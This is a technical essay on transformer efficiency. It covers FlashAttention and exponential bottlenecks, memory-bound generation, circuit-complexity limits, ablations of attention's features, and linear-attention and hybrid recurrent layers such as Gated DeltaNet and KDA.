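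FlashAttention's result is exact apart from rounding. During training, it does some arithmetic twice, because recomputing the scores for the gradients is faster than storing and fetching them. In *Chopper*, Kurzynski, Aga and Wu (2025) report a 7.6-times speed-up for attention.

Kurzynski and colleagues also timed the training of Llama 3 8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, on eight of AMD's MI300X GPUs. Matrix multiplications took about 60 per cent of the time spent on predictions and gradients. The true share was higher, because this figure leaves out the two multiplications inside attention, which they counted under FlashAttention-2. It is therefore not directly comparable with the 61 per cent from 2020. They also used no automatic fusion for the remaining steps, so normalisation and activation functions still required separate reads and writes to memory.

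### When exponentials become the bottleneck

Once attention is no longer slowed by main memory, the GPU's limited speed at computing exponentials starts to matter. Each score needs one exponential and 4*d_h* matrix FLOPs, where *d_h* is the head width. Half of those FLOPs compute the score, and half apply the resulting weight to a value. For heads 128 numbers wide, that is 512 matrix FLOPs per exponential, and the B200 can do 512 matrix FLOPs in the time it takes to do one exponential. The exponentials therefore take as long as all the matrix arithmetic, although they are only about 0.2 per cent of the operations. For heads 64 wide, they would take twice as long as the matrix arithmetic.

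FlashAttention-4, which Zadouri and colleagues wrote for Blackwell, deals with this in three ways. It computes the softmax for one tile while the tensor cores multiply another, approximates some of the exponentials with a polynomial on otherwise idle arithmetic units, and skips rescaling when the largest score has barely changed. It reaches 71 per cent of the chip's peak speed for matrix multiplication.

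A later kernel gets closer to the limit. In a profile from *Efficient FlashAttention on Blackwell via Fixed-Shift Softmax and Persistent Scheduling* (2026), with 8,192 tokens and heads 128 wide, the tensor cores were active for 2,048 of every 2,125 cycles. Removing the softmax could speed up that kernel by at most 3.7 per cent at the same clock speed. These figures are for computing predictions, and when computing gradients, traffic to the chip's local memory can take slightly longer than the matrix arithmetic.

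By contrast, Mickeler, Lion and colleagues (2026), in *Integrated electro-optic attention nonlinearities for transformers*, say softmax can take 22 per cent of GPT-2's running time at 8,192 tokens, although it makes up 0.56 per cent of the operations. They propose computing it with light. Replacing softmax could therefore save about a fifth of the running time or almost none, depending on which kernel the replacement is compared with.

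### Training on every position at once

Large matrices are only useful if there are enough tokens to fill them. A transformer has enough during training because the causal mask lets it apply each weight matrix to all the tokens in a text with a single multiplication.

A classical recurrent network can't do this. It reads the text in order and keeps a state vector *h*, which it updates at every token:

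h_t = tanh(x_t U + h_{t−1} W)

The products *x_t U* don't depend on one another, so a program can compute them all together. But it can't compute *h_{t−1}W* until it has finished the previous token. A text of 1,024 tokens therefore takes 1,024 updates in sequence, while Zhao and colleagues' transformer always goes through 24 blocks.

A recurrent network may need no more FLOPs than a transformer, and it can still use large matrices if it trains on several hundred texts in parallel. But its updates for each text must run one after another. Each update is a small computation, and adding chips doesn't reduce the number that must run in sequence. "Attention Is All You Need" gives this as a main reason for replacing recurrence with attention. Some newer recurrent layers avoid the problem by removing the non-linear function from the state update.

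### What one pass can't compute

The design that lets a transformer train in parallel also limits what it can represent. A transformer does a fixed number of sequential steps no matter how long the text is, and some problems seem to need more steps as they get longer.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) proved in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* that a constant-depth threshold circuit can compute anything a transformer computes in one pass, provided the transformer has a fixed number of layers and the precision of each number grows only with the logarithm of the text's length. A threshold circuit is a network of simple gates, each of which checks whether enough of its inputs are on. Constant depth means that the circuit can get wider for longer inputs, but not deeper.

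Suppose a text lists swaps among five cups, such as "swap the first and the fourth", and the model has to say where the first cup ends up. Most complexity theorists believe that no constant-depth threshold circuit can solve this for lists of every length. If they are right, no transformer can do so in one pass, whatever its parameters. With four cups or fewer, an algebraic shortcut works at constant depth. A small recurrent network can solve the five-cup problem for any length by making one update per swap.

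The limit applies to arbitrarily long lists and is less severe in practice. A model can combine neighbouring swaps in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, until one result remains. For 1,024 swaps this takes 10 rounds, which could fit in 24 blocks. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) proved in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* that a depth growing with the logarithm of the text's length is enough for problems of this kind. Gradient descent may still not find parameters that do this.

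Generating intermediate tokens relaxes the limit, because every new token goes through the whole model and can depend on all the earlier ones. In the cups problem, the model can write down the cup's position after each swap, which makes each step easy. Merrill and Sabharwal (2024), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, proved that the gain depends on how many tokens the model may write. If the number of tokens grows with the logarithm of the input's length, they add little. If it is proportional to the length, transformers can solve any problem that a machine with a fixed set of states can solve in one pass over the input, including the cups problem. If it is polynomial in the length, they can solve exactly the problems that ordinary computers can solve in polynomial time. The last two results assume a slightly more general form of normalisation than usual.

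### Why generating text is limited by memory

Writing intermediate tokens brings back the sequential work that the transformer avoids in training, because the model can't start on a token until it has chosen the one before. Each matrix multiplication then processes only one row, for one token, and its arithmetic intensity falls to about 1 FLOP per byte moved to or from memory.

The weights of Zhao and colleagues' model take up 2.4 GB at two bytes each. An H100 needs at least 0.73 milliseconds to read them, while the 2.6 billion FLOPs for one token would take less than 0.003 milliseconds at full speed. The chip would therefore spend more than 99 per cent of its time waiting for data. For the same reason, How To Scale Your Model calculates a minimum of about 10 milliseconds per token for a model with 200 billion parameters spread over 32 TPUs.

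Profiles of running models therefore need careful reading. *A Systematic Characterization of LLM Inference on GPUs* (2025) found that dense matrix kernels took most of the time both when a model read a prompt and when it generated text. While reading a prompt, the chip processes many tokens together, as in training. Kundu, Guo and colleagues (2024) explain in *Performance Modeling and Workload Analysis of Distributed Large Language Model Training* that during generation the matrices are long and thin, and most of the time goes to fetching them from memory.

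Serving many users at once helps, because one reading of the weights can produce a token for each of them. It doesn't help with attention, since each user's text has its own stored keys and values. In Zhao and colleagues' design, four query heads share each key and value, so attention does about 4 FLOPs per byte read, regardless of the number of users or the length of their texts. With 300 users and 1,024 tokens each, the keys and values take up 15 GB, six times as much as the weights. Measurements in *SLIM* (2026) fit this calculation. Attention during generation was memory-bound in every configuration, and its FLOPs per byte hardly changed as the stored text grew.

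NVIDIA calls generation "fundamentally memory subsystem bound", and Google now makes separate chips for training and serving. *Inside the eighth-generation TPU* (Gupta and Mugazambi, 2026) lists 12.6 quadrillion 4-bit FLOPs per second and 6.5 TB/s of memory bandwidth for the training chip. The serving chip has a fifth less arithmetic throughput, a third more memory bandwidth and three times as much on-chip memory.

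### Did the transformer win a hardware lottery?

Sara Hooker (2020) argued in *The Hardware Lottery* that a research idea can succeed because it suits the available hardware and software rather than because it is better than the alternatives. Neural networks are one of her main examples. Researchers had worked out the basic training methods by the 1980s, but deep networks became widely successful only after people began training them on GPUs, which were designed for video games.

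The transformer fits this description in some ways. Its main advantage over earlier recurrent networks is that it can train on all positions at once, which matters only on highly parallel chips. Manufacturers have since adapted their chips to it. Google's training chip can overlap softmax and normalisation with matrix multiplication, and Rubin computes 16-bit exponentials four times as fast per cycle as Blackwell. A new design now has to compete with the transformer on hardware that engineers have tuned for it.

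Luck in hardware explains only part of this. Matrix multiplication does *n*³ work on *n*² numbers, so it reuses each number many times, which would be an advantage on any chip that computes faster than it fetches data. Recurrent networks also consist mostly of matrix multiplications, so matrix units alone can't explain why transformers overtook them. Gundlach and colleagues measured training in FLOPs, not hours, and found that LSTMs scaled worse than transformers. Slow hardware can't directly account for that gap, although it may have discouraged people from improving LSTMs.

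In *Scalable MatMul-free Language Modeling*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested this more directly by building language models of up to 2.7 billion parameters without matrix multiplication. They restricted every weight in the large matrices to −1, 0 or 1. With weights (1, 0, −1, 1) and inputs (0.5, 2, 1, 3), for example, the output is 0.5 − 1 + 3 = 2.5, which takes only additions and subtractions. Restricting the weights doesn't remove the matrix multiplications in attention, where both matrices are computed from the text, so they replaced attention with a recurrent layer that multiplies vectors element by element.

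The experiment's largest model averaged 49.9 per cent on a set of multiple-choice tests, compared with 50.7 per cent for a conventional transformer of the same size. At that scale, a model can come close to a transformer without precise weights or attention. The model's layers avoid multiplying individual numbers, but each output is still a weighted sum of all the inputs, which is matrix multiplication in the mathematical sense.

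The training also relied on ordinary matrix multiplication. Gradient descent can't make small adjustments to a weight that must be −1, 0 or 1, so the program kept a more precise copy of each weight, updated that copy, and rounded it for every prediction. To show how much power additions alone could save, Zhu and colleagues had to move the model from GPUs to a reprogrammable chip they configured for it.

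## Which features of attention does a language model need?

Zhu and colleagues' model came close to a transformer without any attention, so some of what attention does must be replaceable. Attention combines four features, which an experimenter can remove separately:

- **Mixing:** information moves from earlier tokens to later ones.
- **Dependence on the text:** a different text produces different attention weights.
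- **The formula:** the weights come from dot products between queries and keys, followed by a softmax.
- **Current-layer queries and keys:** each layer computes them from vectors that already contain the results of earlier layers, not from the original token embeddings.

In *Deconstructing Attention*, Xue, Moosavi and Aletras (2025) trained language models on up to 15 billion tokens, changing one feature of attention at a time in all 24 layers. The models all had the same number of parameters, about 500 million.

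| Variant | What replaces standard attention | Average accuracy (%) | WikiText perplexity | LAMBADA accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Nothing | 51.9 | 38.1 | 22.9 |
| No mixing | A gated feed-forward layer that processes each token alone | 40.0 | 993.5 | 0.0 |
| Quadratic | A quadratic approximation to the softmax's exponential | 50.2 | 47.9 | 18.5 |
| Self-scored | One score per token, from its own query and key | 39.3 | about 9,000 | 0.0 |
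| Random reference | Queries and keys computed from the same random vectors for every text | 48.0 | 84.8 | 1.3 |
| Fixed passage | Queries and keys computed from the same web text every time | 50.0 | 79.1 | 1.4 |
| Raw embeddings | Queries and keys computed from the token embeddings in every layer | 49.4 | 79.9 | 3.3 |

The average covers seven tests, mostly multiple-choice questions about science and common sense. WikiText consists of Wikipedia articles. In LAMBADA, the model predicts the last word of a passage, and people need the whole passage to guess it. The perplexities appear to be per word, not per token, because Xue and colleagues give a value of about 300,000 for random guessing, while their vocabulary has only about 50,000 tokens.

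In the random-reference and fixed-passage variants, training still shapes the attention weights. The model just has to use the same weights for every text.

### Mixing is essential in the strictest sense

The model without mixing scored 40.0 per cent, where chance is 39.9. Each of its predictions depended only on the current token, so its perplexity was 993.5 with either 128 or 2,048 tokens of context. The standard model's perplexity fell from 69.9 to 38.1 over the same range. The model without mixing did learn which words tend to follow which, or its perplexity would have stayed near 300,000, but even a much larger version couldn't use earlier tokens.

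### What the average accuracy hides

Xue and colleagues report that the variants that keep the core structure of attention restore over 92 per cent of the standard model's average accuracy. The lowest-scoring of these variants averages 48.0, compared with 51.9 for the standard model. Percentages of total accuracy overstate how well the variants perform, because by the same calculation the model without mixing restores 77 per cent while doing no better than chance. The standard model scores only 12 points above chance, and of those points the random-reference model keeps 68 per cent, the raw-embedding model 79 per cent and the fixed-passage model 84 per cent.

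Some of the tests also provide little information about models this small. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the standard model scored 56.6 per cent, below the 62.2 per cent it would have scored by always giving the more common answer.

Performance drops much more in language modelling. With fixed weights or raw embeddings, perplexity roughly doubles and LAMBADA accuracy falls from 22.9 per cent to between 1 and 3 per cent. These models also gain little from distant text. Extending the context from 1,024 to 2,048 tokens lowers their perplexity by only about 2 per cent, compared with 9 per cent for the standard model.

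### How much the formula matters

The quadratic variant replaces the exponential e^x in the softmax with 1 + x + x²/2. A token with a score of 4 then gets 13 times the weight of a token with a score of 0, instead of 55 times, so it is harder for the model to concentrate on one token. This raised the loss by about 0.23 nats per word, far less than fixing the weights did, and LAMBADA accuracy stayed at 18.5 per cent. The model evidently doesn't need the exact exponential, though it does lose something without it. (The quadratic version also makes attention a linear-time layer, a family that the next section covers. Other replacements for softmax, such as the sigmoid, come up later with the tests at 1 to 3 billion parameters.)

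The self-scored variant changes much more. Token *j* gets a single score *s_j* from its own query and key, and the weight that token *i* gives it is

A_ij = exp(s_j) / Σ_{k≤i} exp(s_k).

The weights still depend on the text, but the ratio between the weights of two earlier tokens is the same for every later token. If "Oslo" gets twice the weight of "Tuesday" at one position, it gets twice the weight at every later position, even where the next word should be a day of the week.

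This model failed to train at 500 million parameters. Its accuracy was at chance, and its perplexity was about 90,000 in the paper's main table but 9,026 in a breakdown by context length. Some of its attention scores went above 1,000, large enough to put nearly all the weight on one token.

A larger version of the self-scored model, with 1.7 billion parameters, trained on 45 billion tokens without collapsing. It normalised its queries and keys, which kept the scores from growing too large. Its perplexity was 67.3, compared with 27.6 for standard attention, and its LAMBADA accuracy was 8.1 per cent, compared with 28.9 per cent. The smaller model's collapse was therefore a training failure and doesn't prove that such a model can't represent language. The gap at 1.7 billion parameters is a better measure of what a model loses when it can't compare tokens in pairs.

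### Induction heads

The raw-embedding model has a perplexity of 79.9 and the fixed-passage model 79.1. These are oddly close, given that the raw-embedding model's attention weights change with the text. A likely reason is that neither model can build an induction head, which *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) describes as a head that continues repeated sequences. If A was followed by B earlier in the text and A appears again, the head makes B more likely.

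For example, a text begins "Tove Brandt rang. Nobody answered, so Tove", and each name is one token. A model can predict "Brandt" in three steps:

1. In an early layer, a previous-token head copies information about each token into the vector of the token after it. The vector for "Brandt" now records that "Tove" came just before.
2. In a later layer, the query of the second "Tove" matches the keys of tokens that record a preceding "Tove". "Brandt" gets most of the weight.
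3. The same head copies "Brandt" into the vector of the second "Tove", which raises its logit.

A single attention layer isn't enough because "Brandt" and the second "Tove" have no information in common at first, as *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) explains. *Birth of a Transformer* (2023) similarly describes the later head as matching on the earlier head's output.

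Copying from the previous token could use fixed weights, since the distance is always one. The matching step needs weights that depend on the text, because "Brandt" could be anywhere in it. It also needs keys from the current layer, since the embedding of "Brandt" is the same whether "Tove" or "Willy" came before it. With raw embeddings, the second "Tove" can match the first one, but the first "Tove" has no information about "Brandt", because the causal mask blocks information from later tokens.

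Xue and colleagues conclude that current-layer queries and keys are "not as essential" as they expected. The average accuracy is consistent with this. But when every layer used raw embeddings, the model gained almost nothing from attention weights that depend on the text, and it failed at LAMBADA, where the missing word often appears earlier in the passage.

Repetition is common enough for this to affect the loss. In *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025), a model could predict 31.7 per cent of the 41.7 billion training tokens by finding an earlier occurrence of the preceding token and copying what followed it. Many of these tokens must complete common pairs such as "of the", which a model can guess without looking back, so induction heads probably improve predictions for a smaller share.

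When Feucht, Todd and colleagues removed induction heads from trained models in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025), the models paraphrased text that they would otherwise have copied word for word. The models could still translate words, which depended on a second kind of induction head that copies the meaning of whole words. Three-step copying is therefore only part of how large models use their context. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) adds that the two heads are enough for this behaviour in a two-layer model with only attention, but that the mechanism is more complex in larger models with feed-forward layers.

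### Freezing the matrices without freezing the weights

*Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?* (Dong, Noci and colleagues, 2025) separates the effect of learning the query and key matrices from the effect of having attention weights that depend on the text. Its Frozen-QK model keeps the query and key matrices at their random starting values and trains everything else. Its MixiT model replaces the table of attention weights with a random matrix that stays the same throughout training and for every text.

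| Task | Standard | Frozen-QK | MixiT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss on FineWeb-edu, educational web pages (nats) | 3.05 | 3.16 | 4.08 |
| Loss on Wikitext-103, Wikipedia articles (nats) | 2.78 | 3.07 | 3.73 |
| Retrieval from up to 30 pairs | 100% | 97% | 11% |
| Repeated induction | 100% | 97% | 49% |
| Adding ten-digit numbers | 98.6% | 100% | 100% |
| Checking that parentheses balance | 95.8% | 97.4% | 96.2% |
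| Judging whether a review is positive | 90.6% | 90.9% | 92.6% |

In the retrieval task, the model reads a list of random keys and values, such as "k₁ v₁ k₂ v₂ k₃ v₃", followed by one of the keys again, and has to output that key's value. An induction head does this. The repeated-induction task chains up to 16 such steps, each starting from the token that the previous step found.

Frozen-QK can do these tasks because freezing the matrices doesn't freeze the attention weights. If M is the frozen product W_Q W_Kᵀ, the score is u_i M u_jᵀ, apart from the scaling. M stays the same, but *u_i* and *u_j* come from embeddings and earlier layers, which still learn. Suppose

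M = ( 0 2 ; −1 0 )

where the semicolon separates the rows, and both tokens have the vector (1, 0). Their score is 0. If an earlier layer learns to change the second token's vector to (1, 3), then u_i M is (0, 2), and the score becomes 0 · 1 + 2 · 3 = 6. Before the softmax divides by the sum, that token's weight rises by a factor of e⁶, or about 400, although M hasn't changed.

A real model has many random matching matrices, one per head, and training can adapt the vectors to whichever are useful. Dong and colleagues found a working induction head in a two-layer Frozen-QK model. A head in the first layer attended to the previous token, and a head in the second picked out the right value. They also proved that one attention layer with frozen random query and key matrices, followed by a feed-forward layer, can approximate any continuous function in which each output depends only on the current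 and earlier tokens. The theorem covers inputs of limited size and allows as many heads as necessary, so it doesn't show that a model of ordinary size would perform as well without learned query and key matrices.

Frozen-QK's loss was higher than the standard model's by 0.11 nats on FineWeb-edu and 0.29 on Wikitext-103, and its retrieval got worse faster as the number of pairs grew. But it trained on 24 per cent more samples per second, so the gap would be smaller for equal training time. The models were small, with at most 12 layers, and processed texts of 256 tokens. At that size, learning the query and key matrices seems to be useful for efficiency but not essential.

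Attention scores depend on the query and key matrices only through their product, so having both is partly redundant. Karbevski and Mijoski (2025), in *Key and Value Weights Are Probably All You Need*, removed the query matrix and used a slice of the token's vector as each head's query. Their model had 117 million parameters and reached a loss of 2.944, the same as an ordinary model with 124 million. Ordinary models reduced to about 117 million parameters reached 2.955 and 2.956. However, they searched for a good learning rate for their design and gave the ordinary models the usual GPT-2 rate, so some of the advantage may come from tuning.

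### When fixed weights are enough

MixiT did as well as the standard model at adding numbers, checking parentheses and judging whether reviews were positive. Fixed weights suit addition because the digits that belong together are always in the same positions. Judging a review may only require adding up how positive its words are. Retrieval is harder with fixed weights because the position of the right value changes from one text to the next.

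MixiT's failure at retrieval doesn't prove that every model with fixed attention weights would fail. Dong and colleagues point out that fixed weights make the attention layer linear, so it can't represent an induction head by itself. But if the vectors were wide enough to keep all 30 pairs separate, the feed-forward layer that follows could in principle compare the key with each pair. This would use parameters very inefficiently, and the inefficiency would grow with the length of the text.

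Besides not depending on the text, MixiT's attention weights are random instead of learned. MixiT also has no softmax, and its heads can't consistently attend to the previous token. Some of its 1.03-nat deficit on FineWeb-edu probably comes from these other differences. The fixed-weight models of Xue and colleagues are a better test of whether attention needs to depend on the text, because their weights are learned before being fixed. They still had twice the perplexity of standard attention.

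Learned attention also helped models memorise facts. Dong and colleagues trained models of the same width on about 262,000 random associations. The standard model stored 2.98 bits per trained parameter, compared with 2.25 for Frozen-QK and 2.18 for MixiT. The standard model learned every association, so its capacity may be higher. Having attention that depends on the text can't explain much of this difference, because Frozen-QK has it and stored only slightly more than MixiT. Freezing the feed-forward layers instead harmed memorisation more.

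### Not every layer needs standard attention

The results look very different if only half the layers change. Xue and colleagues also trained hybrid models, with a variant in the odd-numbered layers and standard attention in the even-numbered ones:

| Variant in the odd layers | Average accuracy (%) | WikiText perplexity | LAMBADA accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 51.9 | 38.1 | 22.9 |
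| No mixing | 48.7 | 45.8 | 20.8 |
| Quadratic | 51.6 | 39.4 | 23.7 |
| Self-scored | 52.9 | 39.4 | 23.8 |
| Random reference | 49.8 | 39.3 | 22.0 |
| Fixed passage | 52.6 | 38.5 | 20.3 |
| Raw embeddings | 51.8 | 38.7 | 23.8 |

When combined with standard layers, the self-scored variant, which had failed completely on its own, had the highest average accuracy. Xue and colleagues think the standard layers stabilise training, since the self-scored layers' scores stayed below 10 in the hybrid. The fixed-weight hybrids may also work because they can form induction heads. A layer with fixed weights can copy from the previous token, and a standard layer above it can do the matching.

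Mixing alone accounts for most of what attention contributed in the odd layers. Perplexity was 45.8 without any mixing in those layers, 39.3 with fixed weights from a random reference, and 38.1 with full attention. At 1.7 billion parameters, the random-reference hybrid was also close to full attention, with a perplexity of 28.0 against 27.6.

Xue and colleagues also deleted the odd layers from the finished hybrids without retraining, and every hybrid's performance fell to chance. This confirms that the remaining layers had come to rely on the deleted ones, but it doesn't show how well a model with only the 12 standard layers would have done if trained from scratch.

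*Hierarchical Shift Mixing* (Forchheimer, 2026) reports a similar pattern in a much smaller test. Each layer combines a token with one earlier token, at a distance that doubles from layer to layer (1, 2, 4 and so on). The simplest version is a weighted sum with two learned numbers per layer. Models of this kind came close to softmax attention, and some hybrids did better than it. But the models had 5.1 million parameters and a context of 128 tokens, and they were trained on stories for young children, which probably require little long-distance retrieval.

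Some heads within a layer can also use fixed attention weights. Li, Tai and colleagues (2026), in *When Can Attention Heads Be Statically Defined?*, stopped training halfway and found the quarter of heads whose weights varied least between texts. They fixed each of these heads to its average pattern and resumed training. The final perplexity was 0.77 per cent higher in a model with 124 million parameters and 0.51 per cent higher in one with a billion, both increases of less than 0.01 nats. Fixing half the heads raised perplexity by 2.5 and 2.0 per cent. When they fixed a quarter of the heads only at the end of training, so that the small model couldn't adapt, its perplexity rose by 8.2 per cent.

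The fixed heads did not hurt retrieval. After Li and colleagues briefly trained the small models to recall values from lists of 8 pairs, the version with fixed heads got 54 per cent right on lists of 64 pairs, while the ordinary one got less than 30 per cent. Some heads may contribute little, though. Deleting a quarter of the small model's heads raised perplexity even less than fixing a quarter, provided that Li and colleagues chose the heads that affected the loss least.

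Models seem to need some layers whose attention weights depend on the text. Xue and colleagues found that standard attention in one layer out of four was enough to keep perplexity around 40, even with random-reference or self-scored attention in the rest. When they kept standard attention only in the last layer and used the random reference everywhere else, most results stayed close to those of the standard model, but LAMBADA accuracy fell to zero. This model still has the layers an induction head needs, a matching layer above a layer that copies from the previous token. But fixed attention weights in the first 23 layers may give the last layer too little information when the answer depends on a whole passage.

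## Can a cheaper layer replace attention?

Fixing the attention weights makes a layer simpler but doesn't save much computation on a long text, because the layer still combines every token with all the earlier ones. Doubling the length of the text quadruples the number of pairs. For a text of a million tokens, scoring the pairs and averaging the values in Zhao and colleagues' 1.2-billion-parameter design would take about 90 times as much computation as multiplying by the weight matrices.

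The memory needed to store keys and values also grows with the length of the text. Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Olmo Hybrid*, calculate that one layer with 8 sets of keys and values, each 128 numbers wide, needs 128 MiB for 32,768 tokens. For a million tokens it would need about 4 GB per user, and a large model has dozens of layers.

### Attention without the softmax

If a head had no softmax and no causal mask, its output would be (QKᵀ)V, and the program could do the multiplications in a different order:

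(QKᵀ)V = Q(KᵀV)

For *n* tokens and a head *d* numbers wide, QKᵀ has *n* × *n* entries, and computing (QKᵀ)V takes 4*n*²*d* FLOPs. Computing Q(KᵀV) gives the same result in 4*nd*² FLOPs, because KᵀV has only *d* × *d* entries. With 32,768 tokens and a head width of 128, that is 256 times fewer. Softmax attention can't use this order because it has to exponentiate every entry of QKᵀ before multiplying by V.

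Katharopoulos, Vyas and colleagues (2020), in *Transformers are RNNs*, used this regrouping to build linear attention, whose cost grows in proportion to the length of the text. A language model also needs the causal mask, so it builds up the product of keys and values one token at a time. Treating each token's query, key and value as columns,

S_t = S_{t−1} + v_t k_tᵀ
o_t = S_t q_t

Multiplying this out gives o_t = Σ_{j≤t} (k_j · q_t) v_j, which is attention with raw scores as the weights. The matrix S is a fixed-size memory. Once the model has added a token to S, it can discard that token's key and value.

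The three tokens in the earlier worked example had keys (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) and values (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1). Adding up their products gives

S = ( 1 2 ; 2 1 )

and the third token's query, (1, 1), reads out (3, 3). Dividing by the sum of its scores, 4, gives (0.75, 0.75), which happens to match the softmax result.

Raw scores can be negative and don't favour the best match as strongly as a softmax does. Katharopoulos and colleagues therefore first pass queries and keys through a function φ, so that the weight is φ(q) · φ(k). The quadratic variant that Xue and colleagues tested, with weight 1 + x + x²/2, also fits this form. For vectors of two numbers,

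φ(q) = (1, q₁, q₂, q₁²/√2, q₁q₂, q₂²/√2)

gives exactly that weight. For a head 64 numbers wide, φ would produce 2,145 numbers, and S would grow from 4,096 entries to 137,280. Ordinary attention could store the keys and values of about 1,070 tokens in the same space, so this version saves memory only on longer texts. Reproducing the exponential exactly would take infinitely many features.

Katharopoulos and colleagues reported that linear attention performed similarly to ordinary transformers and generated very long sequences up to 4,000 times faster. But in language modelling, linear attention long performed worse than softmax attention, even on short texts, as Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *Kimi Linear*, a report from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI.

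### Correcting and forgetting

One reason is that plain linear attention can only add to its memory. Suppose a text sets a variable and later changes it. If both mentions have the key (1, 0), but the first has the value (0, 1) and the second has the value (1, 0), then looking up the key returns their sum, (1, 1), instead of the new value.

The delta rule fixes this by looking up the key first and writing only the difference between the new value and what the memory returns. In the example, the memory returns (0, 1), so the layer writes (1, 0) − (0, 1) = (1, −1) under the key. The next lookup returns the correct value, (1, 0).

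Newer layers also forget. They multiply the whole memory by a number α slightly below 1 at each token and compute α from the token itself. If α stayed at 0.99, less than 1 per cent of an entry would remain after 500 tokens. The main designs combine these two ideas in different ways:

| Layer | New memory after each token |
|---|---|
| Linear attention | S + v kᵀ |
| Mamba-2 | αS + β v kᵀ |
| DeltaNet | S + β (v − Sk) kᵀ |
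| Gated DeltaNet | αS + β (v − αSk) kᵀ |
| Kimi Delta Attention (KDA) | The same as Gated DeltaNet, with a separate α for each coordinate of the key |

The number β, also computed from the token, sets how strongly the layer writes. Mamba-2 is a state-space layer, a type derived from equations for systems that change over time, but its update is nearly the same as linear attention's. The separate α in KDA lets a head keep some information longer than the rest. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reports that replacing Gated DeltaNet with KDA lowered the loss by about 0.02 nats in tests on models with 5 to 15 billion parameters.

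None of these updates applies a non-linear function to S, so a program doesn't have to process the text one token at a time during training. It can cut the text into chunks of, say, 64 tokens. Within each chunk, it computes (QKᵀ)V with the mask, as in ordinary attention but without the softmax. It then adds QS to account for the earlier tokens (with S transposed to fit) and updates S once. A text of 32,768 tokens therefore needs 512 updates in sequence, and nearly all the arithmetic is matrix multiplication. With the delta rule, each correction depends on earlier ones in the same chunk, so the program must first solve a small system of equations.

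### Something attention can't do

A recurrent memory can also represent functions that attention can't. One example is tracking swaps among five cups, which a transformer probably can't do in one pass for lists of every length. Merrill and colleagues use a version of Gated DeltaNet that can. They double the strength of the correction, so that a single update can multiply the memory by I − 2kkᵀ. For k = (1, −1)/√2,

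I − 2kkᵀ = ( 0 1 ; 1 0 )

which swaps two coordinates. The layer can therefore make one update for each swap in the text. Mamba can't do this for five cups, under the same assumption from complexity theory that limits transformers.

Merrill and colleagues trained small models on a version of the task written as code. Gated DeltaNet stayed nearly perfect at every length tested, while the transformer's accuracy fell quickly as the list grew. Without the doubling, Gated DeltaNet got 22 per cent right after 128 updates, barely above the 20 per cent expected from guessing among five answers.

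### What a fixed-size memory can't hold

Suppose a text lists *m* pairs of a name and a token, and a question at the end asks for the token that goes with one of the names. If there are 65,664 possible tokens, there are 65,664^m lists for the same names. A memory of *b* bits has only 2^b states. If there are more lists than states, two different lists must leave the memory in the same state, so the model will give the same answers for both, and at least one of those answers will be wrong. The memory therefore needs about 16 bits per pair, however the model encodes them.

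This limit would in principle allow a Gated DeltaNet layer in Olmo Hybrid, which has a memory of 552,960 numbers (8.8 million bits), to store about 550,000 pairs. The way the layer reads its memory is more restrictive, because each head has keys of 96 numbers and so can return arbitrary values exactly for at most 96 keys. With more keys, lookups return mixtures, though a mixture may still be close enough to the right value for the model to choose the right token. Attention avoids this problem by storing every key and value.

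The limit matters most when the input so far doesn't indicate which information will be needed later. If the question came before the list, a recurrent layer could store only the relevant pair.

*Repeat After Me* (Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues, 2024) proved that a two-layer transformer can copy strings whose length is exponential in the model's size, whereas no model with a fixed-size memory can copy strings of unlimited length. In the paper's experiments, transformers learned to copy from fewer examples and generalised better, and pretrained transformers were far better than pretrained state-space models at retrieving information from a text. *Zoology* (2023) measured recall in efficient language models. According to Merrill and colleagues' summary of this line of work, differences in recall account for most of the gap in loss between linear recurrent models and transformers.

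In Merrill and colleagues' recall test, the model reads a list of zeros and ones and has to give the digit at a stated position. The transformer was nearly perfect. Gated DeltaNet got 83 per cent right on lists of 64 digits and 68 per cent on lists of 128, where guessing would get 50 per cent. Even a small layer's memory can hold 128 bits, so the counting argument can't explain this failure. The layer must have had trouble learning to store the list or to read it back.

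### One layer in four

Most layers in a hybrid model are recurrent, and the rest use full attention, in which a token can attend to every earlier token. *A Systematic Analysis of Hybrid Linear Attention* (2025) compared models with different proportions of the two. The proportion hardly affected average scores on ordinary language tests, which mostly stayed between 0.55 and 0.57. On RULER, a set of retrieval tests on long texts, models with only recurrent layers scored between about 0.1 and 0.35, compared with 0.42 for full attention. Most hybrids with three recurrent layers for each full-attention layer scored close to 0.42 or higher.

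*Kimi Linear* includes a similar test with KDA. The models had 16 layers and used about 650 million parameters per token, and all had the same budget of FLOPs:

| KDA layers per full-attention layer | Validation perplexity | Loss compared with full attention (nats) | Keys and values stored |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.77 | 0 | 100% |
| 1 | 5.66 | −0.019 | 50% |
| 3 | 5.65 | −0.021 | 25% |
| 7 | 5.70 | −0.012 | 12.5% |
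| 15 | 5.82 | +0.009 | 6% |

Even the last model, with only one full-attention layer, was within 0.01 nats of the model that used full attention in every layer. The best proportion was one full-attention layer in four, which Xue and colleagues also found sufficient when the other layers had deliberately weakened attention.

Moonshot then trained three models with 48 billion parameters, of which 3 billion are active for each token, on the same 1.4 trillion tokens:

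| Test | Full attention | Gated DeltaNet hybrid | KDA hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge and reasoning) | 47.2 | 47.9 | 51.0 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 83.7 | 81.7 | 83.9 |
| RULER, 128,000 tokens | 81.3 | 80.5 | 84.3 |
| Average of eight long-context scores | 52.2 | 51.2 | 54.5 |

The KDA hybrid did best, but it led on long texts partly because its full-attention layers don't rotate queries and keys to mark position. A version that did rotate them averaged 51.8 on the long-context tests, slightly below full attention.

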